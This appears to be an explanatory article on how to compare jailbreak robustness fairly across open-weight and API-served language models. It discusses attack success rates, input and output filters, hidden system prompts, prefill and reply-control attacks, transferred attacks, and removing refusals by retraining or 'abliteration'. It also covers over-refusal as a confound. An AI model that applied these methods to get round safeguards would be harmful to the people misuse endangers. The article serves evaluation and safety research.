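# Comparing jailbreak robustness across open-weight and API-served models fairly

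## What a jailbreak score measures

Companies train large language models to refuse some requests, such as how to make a weapon or set up a phishing website. A jailbreak is an input or a setting that gets a model to help with such a request anyway. The attacker may hide the request in role-play, write it in an encoding, or change the settings under which the model generates text. To measure how well a model resists jailbreaks, testers send it a list of harmful requests, usually disguised, and report the attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of those requests for which a judge rates the attack successful within a stated number of attempts. The judge can be a person, a simple rule or another language model.

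*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), produced for the industry consortium MLCommons, tested eight models on 264 harmful requests, first in plain words and then in disguise. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. The second figure alone would overstate the effect of the disguises, because the models also gave unsafe answers to plain requests. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. That could be real robustness, but it could also mean that the models failed to understand the disguised text, that the judge made mistakes, or that the models had learned to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, whatever it contains.

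Models reach the public in two ways. The developer of an API-served model keeps its weights (the trained parameters) on a server, and everyone else sends requests through an application programming interface, or API. According to CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal on terrorism published at West Point, the developer can update, restrict or withdraw such a model and can see who uses it for what. An open-weight model is a file that anyone with enough computing power can download, run, adapt and pass on, and nobody can recall it. The two groups overlap because many people use open-weight models through a hosting company, which is often the lab that made the model. The same weights can therefore be available at several endpoints, each of which is an address where one provider serves one model. In practice, comparing open and closed models tends to mean comparing a file that the tester runs with a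 service that somebody else runs.

### From request to score

When a tester sends the disguised phishing request to a hosted service, the tester's text is only part of what the model receives. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, lists the other parts of the input: earlier turns of the conversation, tool definitions and results, and the system prompt. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions placed before the user's message, and the model treats it as more trustworthy than anything the user writes. The tester can often supply a system prompt, but the provider may also add text of its own.

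The request next goes through the input filter, a separate program that screens it. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes the filter on the OpenAI models that Microsoft sells through its Azure cloud. Classifiers sort each prompt into categories such as violence and self-harm and rate its severity on four levels. If the severity is above the permitted level, the caller gets an error code instead of an answer, so the tester can't tell whether the model itself would have refused.

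If the request passes, the model writes its answer one word fragment at a time, choosing each from a range of likely candidates. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, so the model can refuse a request once and answer it in full the next time, even if nothing has changed. The answer then goes through an output filter. Microsoft's filter withholds the text or cuts it off, and attaches a code to mark the intervention. If the filtering system is down or too slow, the request goes through unfiltered and the response includes an error message.

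Real systems are harder to divide into separate stages. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes defences developed at Anthropic, including a classifier that checks the answer together with the conversation that led to it, and probes that measure the model's internal activity while it runs. It is unclear whether such a probe is part of the model or part of the filter. The final output goes to the judge, which is part of the tester's setup rather than the service.

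A self-hosted model has fewer steps between the prompt and the response. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, self-hosted GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), its staff downloaded the weights, ran them on servers they controlled with the developer's recommended settings, and added no filters.

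| Stage | Hosted service | Self-hosted open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The tester's text, plus any the provider adds | The tester's choice |
| Input filter | Usually present | Missing, unless the tester adds one |
| Model | The provider picks the version and how to run it | The tester picks both |
| Sampling | The tester sets what the provider exposes | The tester sets everything |
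| Output filter | Usually present | Missing, unless the tester adds one |
| Judge | The tester's | The tester's |

Timm and colleagues observe that providers of hosted models can add defences beyond the model's own training, and that most do. When OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025, it called the accompanying document a model card instead of its usual system card because other people would build the systems. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) notes that anyone who wants the protections of OpenAI's own services may have to add safeguards. CAISI distinguishes model-level safeguards, which are refusals trained into the weights, from system-level safeguards, which are defences added around the model.

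The arithmetic is simple. Let $a$ be the share of attacks that get past the model's training, and $b$ the share of those that the filters then catch. With everything else equal, the hosted service has a success rate of

$$a \times (1 - b).$$

Suppose a self-hosted model and a hosted one are trained equally well, so that half of all attacks get past each model, but the hosted one also has filters that catch four-fifths of the remaining attacks. The self-hosted model then scores 50% and the hosted one 10%. A model with much better training and no filters could also score 10%, so the score alone doesn't show how much of the resistance comes from training and how much from filters. Maple and colleagues accept either a bare model or a larger system with controls around it as a "system under test", and they expect the larger system to resist better.

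### Estimates and estimands

Statisticians have terms for this sort of problem. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), a position paper that first appeared at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025, applies them to jailbreak tests, which makes the rest of the subject much easier to discuss.

They write the target system as $L$. Given a prompt $P$, it returns a response $R = L(P; \varphi)$, where $\varphi$ stands for the configuration: the system prompt, the temperature, the limit on the length of an answer, and whatever other settings govern the output. An attack is a transformation $\tau$ that turns the plain harmful request $P$ into a disguised one, $\tau(P)$. A judge $J$ looks at the response and the original request and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. With $n$ requests, one attack and one attempt at each, the score is

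$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J\big(L(\tau(P_i);\varphi);\,P_i\big).$$

This describes what the tester did but not what the number is for, a question Chouldechova and colleagues address with a medical example. In a hypothetical trial, 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% on the standard one. These figures are facts about the people in the trial. A doctor who prescribes the new treatment also relies on the claim that future patients will do better, and the trial can only give evidence for that. The corresponding quantity in the wider population is the estimand, and the figure from the trial is an estimate of it. Calling the new treatment superior also assumes that three-year survival is the right thing to care about and that side effects and cost do not outweigh it.

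A jailbreak test has the same structure. The estimand depends on what the paper calls a threat model, which has three parts. The first is a success criterion, $s$: the true standard for a harmful answer, as an ideal expert would apply it. The second is a distribution of requests, $\mathcal{D}$, meaning the whole range of harmful requests that the tester cares about, from which the list in the test is a sample. The third is a set of conditions, $\mathcal{C}$, which covers the attacker's knowledge, resources and constraints. For a single attack and one attempt, the estimand is

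$$\alpha = \Pr_{P\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\,s(L(\tau(P);\varphi);\,P)=1\,\big],$$

the probability that the attack truly succeeds on a request drawn from that range. The judge $J$ stands in for $s$, and the list of requests stands in for $\mathcal{D}$. Either can be a poor substitute.

A threat model can also be precise but useless. In the paper's example, a harmful answer is defined as any answer containing the word "hibiscus", which can be measured perfectly. A more realistic problem is that a criterion that returns only 0 or 1 can't record severity. Anthropic points out that some jailbreaks unlock minor misbehaviour and others a wide range of dangerous help, and that the field has no agreed way to describe the difference. Two models with the same ASR may have very different worst cases.

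Chouldechova and colleagues then give two requirements that are together sufficient for a meaningful comparison. The first, conceptual coherence, is that it must make sense to compare the two estimands. In the medical case, comparing three-year survival on the old treatment with two-year survival on the new one would fail this requirement, and adding patients would not fix this. Jailbreak studies make the equivalent mistake fairly often, for example when one score allows hundreds of attempts per request and the other allows one. The second requirement, measurement validity, is that each ASR must be a sound measurement of its own estimand. A judge that makes more mistakes on one model's answers than on another's can produce a gap in ASR between two equally robust models.

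An earlier workshop version of the argument, *Red Teaming*, argued that success rates generally should not be compared across time, settings or systems. The later position is more useful for choosing a model because it sets out the conditions for a legitimate comparison.

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that using the same procedure on every model is neither sufficient nor necessary for a fair comparison. It is not sufficient because the same list of questions stops measuring the same thing once a developer has trained on it. It is not necessary because measuring the same thing can require different materials. A test for toxic speech in Canada, for example, needs one definition of toxicity but different materials in English and French. Even when a tester sends the same 264 prompts to a bare model and to a filtered endpoint, the results can be estimates of two different quantities.

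The framework does not define the boundary of the system $L$. Its list of settings does not mention filters, so a tester can count them as part of the system or leave them out. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) includes them, counting an attack as successful only if it gets past both the input and output filters and produces a harmful answer. The paper notes that jailbreak research has typically left filters out and studied the model's training alone, although real services often have them. Both choices are legitimate, but they define different estimands.

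### Three comparisons, three questions

People usually want one of three comparisons from a jailbreak test. In a weights-only comparison, the tester compares models without outside filters to isolate the effect of training. In an as-deployed comparison, the tester takes each model as users meet it, with whatever filters and instructions come with it. In a full-access comparison, the tester attacks each model with everything its form of release allows, including changes to the weights where those are public. What counts as fair depends on which comparison the tester has chosen. Switching off a provider's filters removes a bias from a weights-only comparison but introduces one in an as-deployed comparison. Retraining an open-weight model to stop refusing would invalidate either of those comparisons, but a full-access comparison is incomplete without it.

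The weights-only comparison is for model developers who want to know whether one way of training refusals works better than another. Microsoft's safety leaderboard for Foundry, its catalogue of models for business customers, comes close to this comparison because Microsoft turns its content filters off for the test. But Microsoft sends harmful requests from a public collection called HarmBench without applying any attacks, and still calls the result an attack success rate. Testers also use HarmBench in different ways. Stanford's HELM Safety leaderboard also uses the plain requests and grades the answers with its own classifier, while the original HarmBench evaluation wrapped the requests in 16 attack methods and used a different classifier, as AIMS's *HarmBench* page records.

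A weights-only comparison between open and closed models is hard for an outsider to make. Outside testers often cannot remove the filters around an API-served model, and they may not know what the filters are. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) concludes that closed models do not generally come with enough information for reliable comparison between models. Some testers have better access. For its capability tests, CAISI used versions of three American models with the system-level safeguards disabled, while the public versions have them enabled. Most academic groups would have to approximate the comparison.

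A business choosing a service, by contrast, wants to know how often the product would produce harmful text, and hardly cares which layer stopped the rest. Timm and colleagues ran an as-deployed comparison in July 2026, testing closed models from four companies through the companies' own APIs. An as-deployed result for an open-weight model needs to specify the host, since the same weights may run without filters on one server and behind two filters on another. When CAISI tested safeguards, it used the American models in the form the public gets and GLM-5.2 with nothing added, which is how someone hosting only the model would encounter it. CAISI warns that tests of GLM-5.2 through Z.ai's API, or through another company's, might give different results, especially on safeguards.

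Buyers do not always get the score they need. Microsoft has told customers that they can use the attack success rate to identify "the safest model" at a given level of quality, but it measures the rate on its leaderboard with its filters off. That is arguably the right figure for a customer who plans to build separate defences. A customer who leaves Microsoft's filters on will be using a different system from the one tested, and the ranking could change if the filters catch more of one model's failures than another's.

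Governments worried about misuse have to consider people who will do more than prompt a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that someone with the weights can train a model further for harmful purposes, undo its safety training, or remove code meant to prevent harmful use. Removing a model's capacity to refuse is called "abliteration", which CTC Sentinel explains as a blend of "ablation" and "obliteration". CAISI did not test any model altered in this way, and says that its results on prompting are a lower bound on how easily GLM-5.2 could be misused. Chouldechova and colleagues also leave attacks that need access to the weights out of their published framework, because those attacks call for a different set-up. A full-access comparison therefore has to extend the conditions $\mathcal{C}$ beyond the cases they worked out.

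An open-weight model may also need a measure other than attack success rate (ASR). If an attacker can remove the model's refusals, its ASR will tend towards the maximum however careful the original training was. The interesting question is then how capable the model is without those refusals, which ASR does not measure. OpenAI tested this with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two open-weight models. Its researchers acted as attackers and retrained the model for biological and chemical tasks and for hacking, then measured its abilities. An internal advisory group concluded that even the retrained versions fell short of the level OpenAI classes as high capability.

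Much of the disagreement over whether open-weight models are less safe comes from answering one of these questions with evidence gathered for another. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), which tests AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools), found that gpt-oss-120b carried out malicious tasks in 70.0% of cases when asked directly, far more often than any proprietary model in the study. The paper attributes the gap to better safety training at the proprietary developers. That conclusion is about the weights alone, so it follows only if nothing outside the weights helped the proprietary models. OpenAI's remark about the extra protections in its own services is a reason to doubt this. Better training may still explain most of the gap, but the 70.0% result isn't enough to establish that.

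*ChannelGuard* (2026) found a different pattern in systems made of several cooperating models. GPT-5 ran behind Microsoft's Azure filter, while two closed models from Anthropic, Sonnet and Haiku, had no such filter and often behaved more like a locally run copy of the open-weight model Llama. The paper does not conclude that open models are less safe in general, though a handful of models in one set-up is too little evidence to rule that out. The results do show that a closed model cannot be assumed to have a filter. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, recommends reporting the conditions of access separately from measured robustness. *ChannelGuard* recommends recording what stopped each attack alongside the final success rate, and doing at least one run without the provider's filter where the provider allows it.

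## The harmful requests, the attacks and the attacker's access

A jailbreak test starts from a list of harmful requests, and a poor list can spoil the comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined the list behind a large study by Chu and colleagues, who had run 17 attack methods against eight models. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests, ten for each of 16 kinds of violation, based on the usage policies of Google, OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft. They also sent the requests without any attack to get a baseline. The baseline success rate was already 31% on Llama 2 7B Chat and 52% on Vicuna 7B, two small open-weight models. In a few categories, including adult content, baselines reached 80–94%.

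Those results may overstate how unsafe the models are, because answering some of the requests doesn't break any reasonable reading of the companies' policies. One asks for tips on using adult dating apps, and another asks how the paid subscriptions of adult websites work. Chu and colleagues also reported success rates above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for political requests, despite OpenAI's rules against political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten political requests against the written policy and found that answering one would clearly break it, seven are borderline, and two are plainly allowed. Many of the ten ask whether the model is able or willing to do something forbidden, and a model that answers "yes" hasn't yet done it.

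Harmless requests on the list also distort the gap between models. Let $h$ be the share of the list that is truly harmful, $\alpha$ the rate at which a model helps with those requests, and $\beta$ the rate at which it answers the harmless remainder. A judge that counts every answer as a success will report

$$h\,\alpha + (1-h)\,\beta.$$

Suppose 60% of the requests on the list are truly harmful and two models each help with 20% of those. The first model answers 90% of the harmless requests and the second answers 50%. The reported rates are then 48% and 32%, so the second model looks much safer, but the whole difference comes from over-refusal (refusing harmless requests). Some of the gap between Vicuna and Llama 2 may also come from over-refusal, though we can't tell how much from the baseline figures.

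### When developers' rules differ

One company can forbid a request that another allows, even when the request is well written. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has safeguards that allow help with developing cyber exploits, according to an evaluation published by NIST, the US standards institute that houses CAISI. If a tester includes exploit requests, Kimi K3 will comply with many of them without any jailbreak, and the test will count these as failures. A model whose developer forbids such help will fail only when an attack works. The difference between the two scores then reflects policy as much as robustness.

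A tester could judge each model against its own developer's policy, but this favors companies with permissive policies, because their models have fewer kinds of request to refuse. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before and after release, does something close to this. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its staff stress-test a company's safeguards by trying to extract answers that violate the company's own policies. This makes sense for helping a company fix its safeguards, but it is a weaker basis for ranking companies unless their policies agree on the requests being tested.

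A tester can avoid the problem by using only requests that every developer forbids. ClearHarm comes close, because its 179 requests are all unambiguously harmful and focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It is probably the best choice for a weights-only comparison, which measures how well training enforces a rule that all the developers share. For the other two comparisons, a tester can reasonably apply a single standard of harm and ignore the developers' policies, because help with hacking a company's network harms the company whether or not the model's developer permits it.

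But a narrow list of grave requests, mostly about weapons, has its own bias because it tests some closed services where they are strongest. AISI found biological misuse to be among the most heavily defended areas, and some protective components cover only one category of request. In a conference talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who works on safeguards at AISI, said the team needed about five hours to break one model's defences on biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm.

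The mix of request categories can reverse a ranking. For example, attacks on a closed service might succeed for 10% of biological requests and 60% of all others, while attacks on an open-weight model succeed for 35% of both. The service's overall attack success rate would be 45% if biological requests made up 30% of the list, which is worse than the open-weight model's 35%, but it would drop to 20% if they made up 80%. A tester can avoid this problem by reporting the categories separately.

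Separate figures for each risk area can show that model A did better than model B on the same cyber requests. Concluding that model A is weaker on cyber than on biology requires some reason to think that the two sets of requests were equally hard, or that both reflect what people really ask. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that nobody calibrates difficulty across risk areas, so the requests in one area may be much harder than those in another.

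### Fixed, adaptive and transferred attacks

Testers can use fixed, adaptive or transferred attacks. A fixed attack is the same for every model. An adaptive attacker watches how a particular model responds and changes the attack to suit it. A transferred attack is developed on one model and then used on another. These categories can overlap. For example, a tester who downloads an old jailbreak and tries it on ten new models is running an attack that is both fixed and transferred.

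Chouldechova and colleagues describe an attack method as a procedure that takes a model $L_0$, requests $D_0$ and a judge $J_0$, and produces a set of transformations $\mathbf{T}=\{\tau_1,\dots,\tau_K\}$. The attack is direct if $L_0$ is the model under test and transferred if it is another model. The score may be computed on the development requests $D_0$ or on different ones. Published success rates come from attacks that differ in both respects, and also in whether one transformation has to serve for every request or each request gets its own.

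Someone who holds a model's weights can calculate how a small change in the prompt would shift the model's reply, and can automate the search for a prompt that works. Attackers can't make that calculation through an API, so they naturally develop these attacks on open-weight models and then try them on closed ones. In a table that includes both, the open-weight model may have been tested with an attack fitted to it, and the closed model with one fitted to a different model. Part of the closed model's apparent robustness would then come from the attack working less well on a model it wasn't built for.

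The best available evidence on the size of that loss is indirect, since it concerns tailoring among open-weight models. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) tested 23 generic attacks on open-weight models, then a few written for particular models. On Qwen3-Next Thinking, from the Chinese company Alibaba, the best generic attack worked on about 32% of requests, one tailored to the model worked on 54.8%, and a further refinement worked on 83.8%. A tester who had stopped at the generic attacks would have placed this model well ahead of its rivals. It probably was somewhat more robust, but by much less than the 32% figure suggests.

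An attack can also transfer to another model without losing effectiveness. When DeepSeek released its open-weight model V4-Pro, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, tried a public jailbreak written for the previous model, V3.2. It worked on every request without modification. The two models come from the same developer and presumably share much of their training, so this is weak evidence about whether an attack would transfer from DeepSeek to Claude. Testers have to measure the loss for each pair of models.

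Running the same fixed attacks on every model can make a comparison unfair, because models have different weak points. In the February study by Struppek and colleagues, one of the strongest generic attacks worked on about two-thirds of requests on average across six models, but the rate was 96.1% on one model and 11.7% on another. A test that used only this attack would show a very large difference in robustness, although other attacks in the same collection broke the second model too. An attacker who wants a harmful answer will use whatever works on the model at hand, so the relevant measure is usually the success rate of the best attack on each model.

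### Choosing the best attack without flattering it

Picking the best attack for each model brings in a statistical error of its own. Write $\alpha(\tau)$ for the true success probability of attack $\tau$. If the tester tries every attack on the test requests and reports the highest score, then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\tau\in\mathbf{T}} \mathrm{ASR}(\tau)\Big] \;\ge\; \max_{\tau\in\mathbf{T}} \alpha(\tau),$$

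because the winner tends to be an attack that was lucky on those particular requests. Suppose 20 attacks each work exactly half the time, and the tester runs each on 100 requests, with independent errors. Each score will typically be off by about five percentage points, and the highest of the 20 will come out at about 59% on average. A model that faced only two of these attacks would get a highest score of about 53%. The two models are equally robust, and the six-point gap comes entirely from the number of attacks.

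Picking the attack on one set of requests and scoring it on another fixes this, bringing both models back to 50%. Struppek and colleagues did so for their tailored attacks, which they developed on borderline requests from outside the test set. But their figure for the best generic attack is the highest of 23 scores on the same requests. With 179 requests and success rates mostly above 70%, this inflates the figure by a few percentage points at most, which is small compared with the effects they report but would matter in a close ranking.

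A fair comparison gives every model the same amount of searching and allows the resulting attacks to differ. Separate data does not correct for unequal searching. If testers spend a week on the open-weight model and an afternoon on the closed one, they will find better attacks on the open-weight model, and those attacks will still do better on fresh requests. FAR.AI's leaderboard gives some idea of how much effort can matter. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), expert adaptation multiplied the number of working universal jailbreaks tenfold on some models.

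An attack can also damage the model in ways the success rate doesn't measure. On gpt-oss-120b, Struppek and colleagues found that a tailored attack and the best generic one each worked on 92.2% of requests. But most of the generic attacks cut the model's score on a set of mathematics problems by 10 to 54 percentage points, while the tailored attack cut it by 4.8. These attacks would differ greatly in usefulness to someone who needed careful reasoning from the model, so testers comparing attacks should also run some harmless problems under each.

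### Old attacks and new patches

The company behind a closed service can read about a published attack and block it the same week, by retraining the model or changing a filter. Davies described finding attacks with OpenAI and Anthropic, reporting them, and working with the companies to fix them. A company can't change weights that other people have already downloaded, which AISI lists among the reasons open-weight systems are hard to defend.

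A test built from well-known jailbreaks partly measures whether the provider has already seen them. Blocking known prompts is an advantage of the hosted service, so it should count towards the score in an as-deployed comparison. It distorts a weights-only comparison, because a block on one famous prompt is weak evidence of how the model would handle a new one. The score also needs a date, because a closed endpoint that resisted an attack in November may have failed against it in June, whereas a released file gives the same results on both dates.

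Disclosure practices may add to the imbalance. FAR.AI tells developers about vulnerabilities they can patch and shares unpatched or unpatchable ones with the wider community. This is a sensible way to limit harm, but if other groups do the same, public collections will accumulate attacks that work on open-weight models, and testers who use those collections will test open-weight models with fresher attacks. Nobody seems to have measured this effect, and it may be small.

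A company may also fail to patch a jailbreak even when it can. The DeepSeek test by Struppek and colleagues used DeepSeek's official API, where the company could have screened for a jailbreak already circulating on social media, but the jailbreak still worked every time.

### What the attacker can control

The attacks described so far use only prompts. An attacker who has the weights can do much more, and API providers also sell some of those capabilities.

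| What the attacker controls | API-served model | Open-weight model on the attacker's own machine |
|---|---|---|
| The user's message | Yes | Yes |
| The system prompt | Often | Yes |
| Part of the model's reply | With some providers | Yes |
| Further training | With some providers, under their rules | Yes |
| Filters around the model | No | Yes |
| The weights themselves | No | Yes |

Moving down this table can have a very large effect. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found that Moonshot's newest open-weight model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but with up to 99.4% under an attack that used control over its reply. Their earlier study of 50 open-weight models found that attacks of this general kind worked on all of them, often on more than 95% of requests.

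These results are strong evidence that training alone does not protect a model from someone who controls its reply. They are weaker evidence of how open models compare with closed ones, because neither study ran the same attacks on closed models. Comparing Kimi's 99.4% with the score of a closed model that faced only disguised prompts would mix the effect of access with the effect of training. Comparing Kimi's 0.3% with that score would be worse, because the 0.3% was measured without an attack.

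In the February study, Struppek and colleagues made the baseline fair by sending each plain request 115 times, matching the number of tries the attacks had. DeepSeek-R1 gave a harmful answer to 83% of requests without any attack, so most of the attacks' apparent success on that model could be achieved by repeating the plain request.

Extra access doesn't always make an attack more successful. In the test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the old public jailbreak used only the user's message and succeeded on 100% of requests. An attack that also used the system prompt reached 99.6%, as did one that added control over the reply. The public attack took about 15 minutes of effort, and the one with the most access took about 150. When a model is this vulnerable to attacks through the user's message alone, equalising access would leave its score almost unchanged.

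An attacker can go further by changing the weights. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) give the full account of OpenAI's retraining of gpt-oss in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They found that further training could bring refusals close to 0% while keeping the model's general ability. They argue that reports on earlier open releases had a key flaw because they measured refusals only in the released version, which a determined attacker will not use. On one biology test, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, so a government could not have learned from that score what the model knew.

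The study by Wallace and colleagues also shows how hard it is to treat rival models alike. They assumed an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, and retrained gpt-oss as such an attacker could. They did not retrain the other open-weight models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and they acknowledge that this understates what those models could do at worst. If anything, the omission strengthens their finding that gpt-oss added little to the risk from existing open models, because full retraining would have raised the other models' scores and narrowed any lead gpt-oss had. For the same reason, the comparison could not support a claim that gpt-oss was the most dangerous of the four.

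The closed model was a version of OpenAI's o3 without refusals, used as an upper limit on what an attacker could get from o3 by jailbreaking it. The retrained gpt-oss scored below o3 on nearly all of OpenAI's internal biology tests, and about level with it on a set run with the non-profit SecureBio.

### Time as a common measure

Success rates near 100% can't be used to distinguish weak defences from very weak ones. AISI instead records how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak, which works across many harmful requests and extracts answers about as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. The experts adapt their attacks to each target, and unusually permissive access shortens the measured time.

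By this measure, the team needed ten minutes to get past one leading system's defences against biological misuse, using an attack that was already public, and more than seven hours for another system released six months later. Open-weight models took much less time to break than well-defended closed ones, but AISI found that they took about as long as closed models from less well-defended providers, or closed models tested on less well-defended kinds of request. Davies put the range among current providers at roughly 30 minutes to five hours. The difference between two closed services can therefore be as important as the difference between open and closed models.

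FAR.AI wrote in its summary of Davies's talk that open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed systems. Davies gave no such ratio in the talk, saying only that there had been "much, much less progress" where attackers can manipulate the weights directly. A single ratio would be hard to interpret anyway, because it would depend on which closed model and which category of request were used in the comparison.

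Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric", which seems right. The time needed depends on who is attacking and what they already know, and a public attack that happens to work can make a model look forty times weaker than its successor. The comparison also covers only a handful of models. Still, time handles differences in access better than a bare success rate does, and it gives some idea of how much effort an attack would take a real person, though AISI expects a novice to need far longer than its staff.

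General ability does not seem to explain these differences. In a public attack competition that AISI ran with the company Gray Swan AI, a model's score on a hard science test accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness ($R^2 = 0.097$). AISI attributes the differences mainly to how much effort companies put into defences. An open-weight developer can also put effort into training, but it cannot make others run its filters.

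### Equal access or realistic access

The argument for giving attackers equal access to both models is the same as for any controlled experiment. If attackers can control one model's reply but can only send messages to the other, nobody can tell whether a gap comes from the training or from the difference in access. Developers of open-weight models would also learn very little about their training from such a test.

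A tester can make access equal in two ways. One is to limit attacks on every model to what the most closed service allows, usually the user's message and perhaps a system prompt. This is cheap, and any academic group can do it. The other is to give attackers the wider access to every model, which needs cooperation from the closed developer. CAISI had something like this wider access for its capability tests, and OpenAI had it for o3. Testing with wider access reveals more about training because it includes attacks that a restricted test can't.

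The obvious objection to equal access is that an attacker who has an open-weight model's file has no reason to honour the restrictions, and the harm doesn't depend on whether the comparison was fair. This matters more as open-weight models get better. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, quotes AISI's finding that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI argues that strong safeguards on the leading systems give society time to prepare before the same abilities become widely available. If an open-weight model with removable safeguards catches up within half a year, that time may be short, and a restricted test would hide this.

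The comparison has to assume realistic access for attackers on both kinds of model, however. An attacker on a closed service risks losing the account, may be monitored, and may find that a method that used to work has stopped working. An attacker with the weights faces none of this but has to run the model somewhere. Moonshot describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as a model in the three-trillion-parameter class, which is far too large for a home computer. Most people who want to misuse it would presumably rent computing power or use a hosting company, which may add filters or withhold some controls. The assumption that the attacker has the weights therefore holds for a well-funded group but only loosely for everyone else.

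A weights-only comparison should use equal access, preferably the wider version where the tester can get it. An as-deployed comparison should give each attacker exactly what the product offers its customers. If one API lets customers control part of the reply and another doesn't, the tester should use that control only on the first. Equalising access there would hide a difference between the providers' safety decisions. In a full-access comparison, the tester should give the attacker realistic access and write down the attacker's assumed skill and budget, as Wallace and colleagues did.

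Even under full access, the success rate does not always reach 100%. When Struppek and colleagues tested versions of three open-weight models whose refusals had already been removed, the rates were 78.2%, 91.6% and 98.3%, about the same as their own attacks achieved on the original models. These differences don't matter much to an attacker who can try again. Some developers now also limit what the model can do. According to a ChinaTechNews report, *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the training of K3.1 Pro while keeping its general coding skills. The 99.4% that FAR.AI measured shows that the model will try to help, but not how good its help with hacking would be.

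It is uncertain whether such gaps in knowledge survive retraining. AISI reported in October 2026 that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models was effective and selective, but might not withstand further training. OpenAI roughly halved the share of some biology data for gpt-oss before release, but Wallace and colleagues found that the model still did about as well on biology as they would have expected without the reduction. A full-access test of a model with filtered data should therefore include an attempt to teach it the missing material.

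## System prompts and other text the tester may not see

Besides the tester's system prompt, a model may receive a default one from its developer and extra text from the company hosting it, such as the date or a safety reminder. A chat template joins all of this into one stream and marks where each speaker starts and stops. *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment* (2024) explains that the template puts the user's words into a fixed slot and commonly contains its own guidelines, such as being polite. A model can therefore receive instructions even if the system prompt is empty.

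| How the tester reaches the model | Tester's own system prompt | Default or inserted instructions | Chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-hosted weights | The tester writes it or leaves it out | The tester can read and remove them | Usually in the model file, where the tester can change it |
| The developer's own API | Usually allowed | Possible, and usually hidden | Usually hidden |
| A third-party host | Usually allowed | Possible, and usually hidden | Usually hidden, and the host may have replaced it |
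| A consumer app | Usually not allowed | Expected, and often hidden | Hidden |

All this text belongs to the configuration $\varphi$ in the notation of Chouldechova and colleagues. It helps to split it into the tester's system prompt, $u$, and everything that others add, $v$. A tester who leaves the system prompt empty sets $u=\varnothing$ but does nothing to $v$. Comparing a self-hosted model A with a hosted model B in this way gives an estimate of

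$$\alpha_A(\varnothing, v_A) - \alpha_B(\varnothing, v_B),$$

where the tester can usually read $v_A$ but not $v_B$. If B's provider has inserted a safety instruction, the comparison will credit its effect to B's training. Statistical tests can sometimes reveal a hidden prompt, but an empty field on the tester's side is no evidence that there isn't one.

### How far a system prompt moves the score

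Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) ran the widest test of system prompts on a single model in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, a study of how to predict efficiently which models are easy to jailbreak. They sent 2,622 prompts to two collections of systems. The first was 82 models from 24 providers, all without a system prompt, reached through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosts. The second was one small open-weight model, Google's Gemma 3 4B, under 100 different system prompts. They picked Gemma because its jailbreak success rate was the closest to the median of the first collection. They used another model, o3-mini, to write the 100 system prompts, which were meant to resemble real uses and covered safety guidelines, tone, roles, limits on format or subject, task instructions and specialist fields.

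Gemma's attack success rate ranged from 22.1% to 79.6% across 100 system prompts, with nothing else changed. The 82 models tested without a system prompt averaged about 51%, with Claude 3 Haiku at 12.5% and GLM-5 at 2.6%. A system prompt could therefore make a middling model look much better or much worse than its peers, but none of the 100 made Gemma as resistant as the most resistant models.

The spread in harmful help is probably narrower than those 57 points. The study's main judge counted any answer as a success if it had at least ten characters and none of 30 refusal phrases. A model told to discuss only cooking might answer a harmful request with a recipe and still count as jailbroken. Across the first collection, the average was 22.6% under a stricter judge based on a language model. Some of the 100 prompts were explicit safety instructions, so the low end partly reflects deliberate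 defence.

In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) avoided that last problem by using system prompts unrelated to safety. They use "operational state" to mean the condition that earlier text leaves a model in just before the harmful request arrives. They compared a baseline with five states, each produced by a short description of an open, conscientious, extraverted, agreeable or neurotic personality. They used three published methods to build attacks against the baseline, then replayed the same attack text in each state. The tests used 50 harmful requests and seven open-weight models with 7 to 13 billion parameters.

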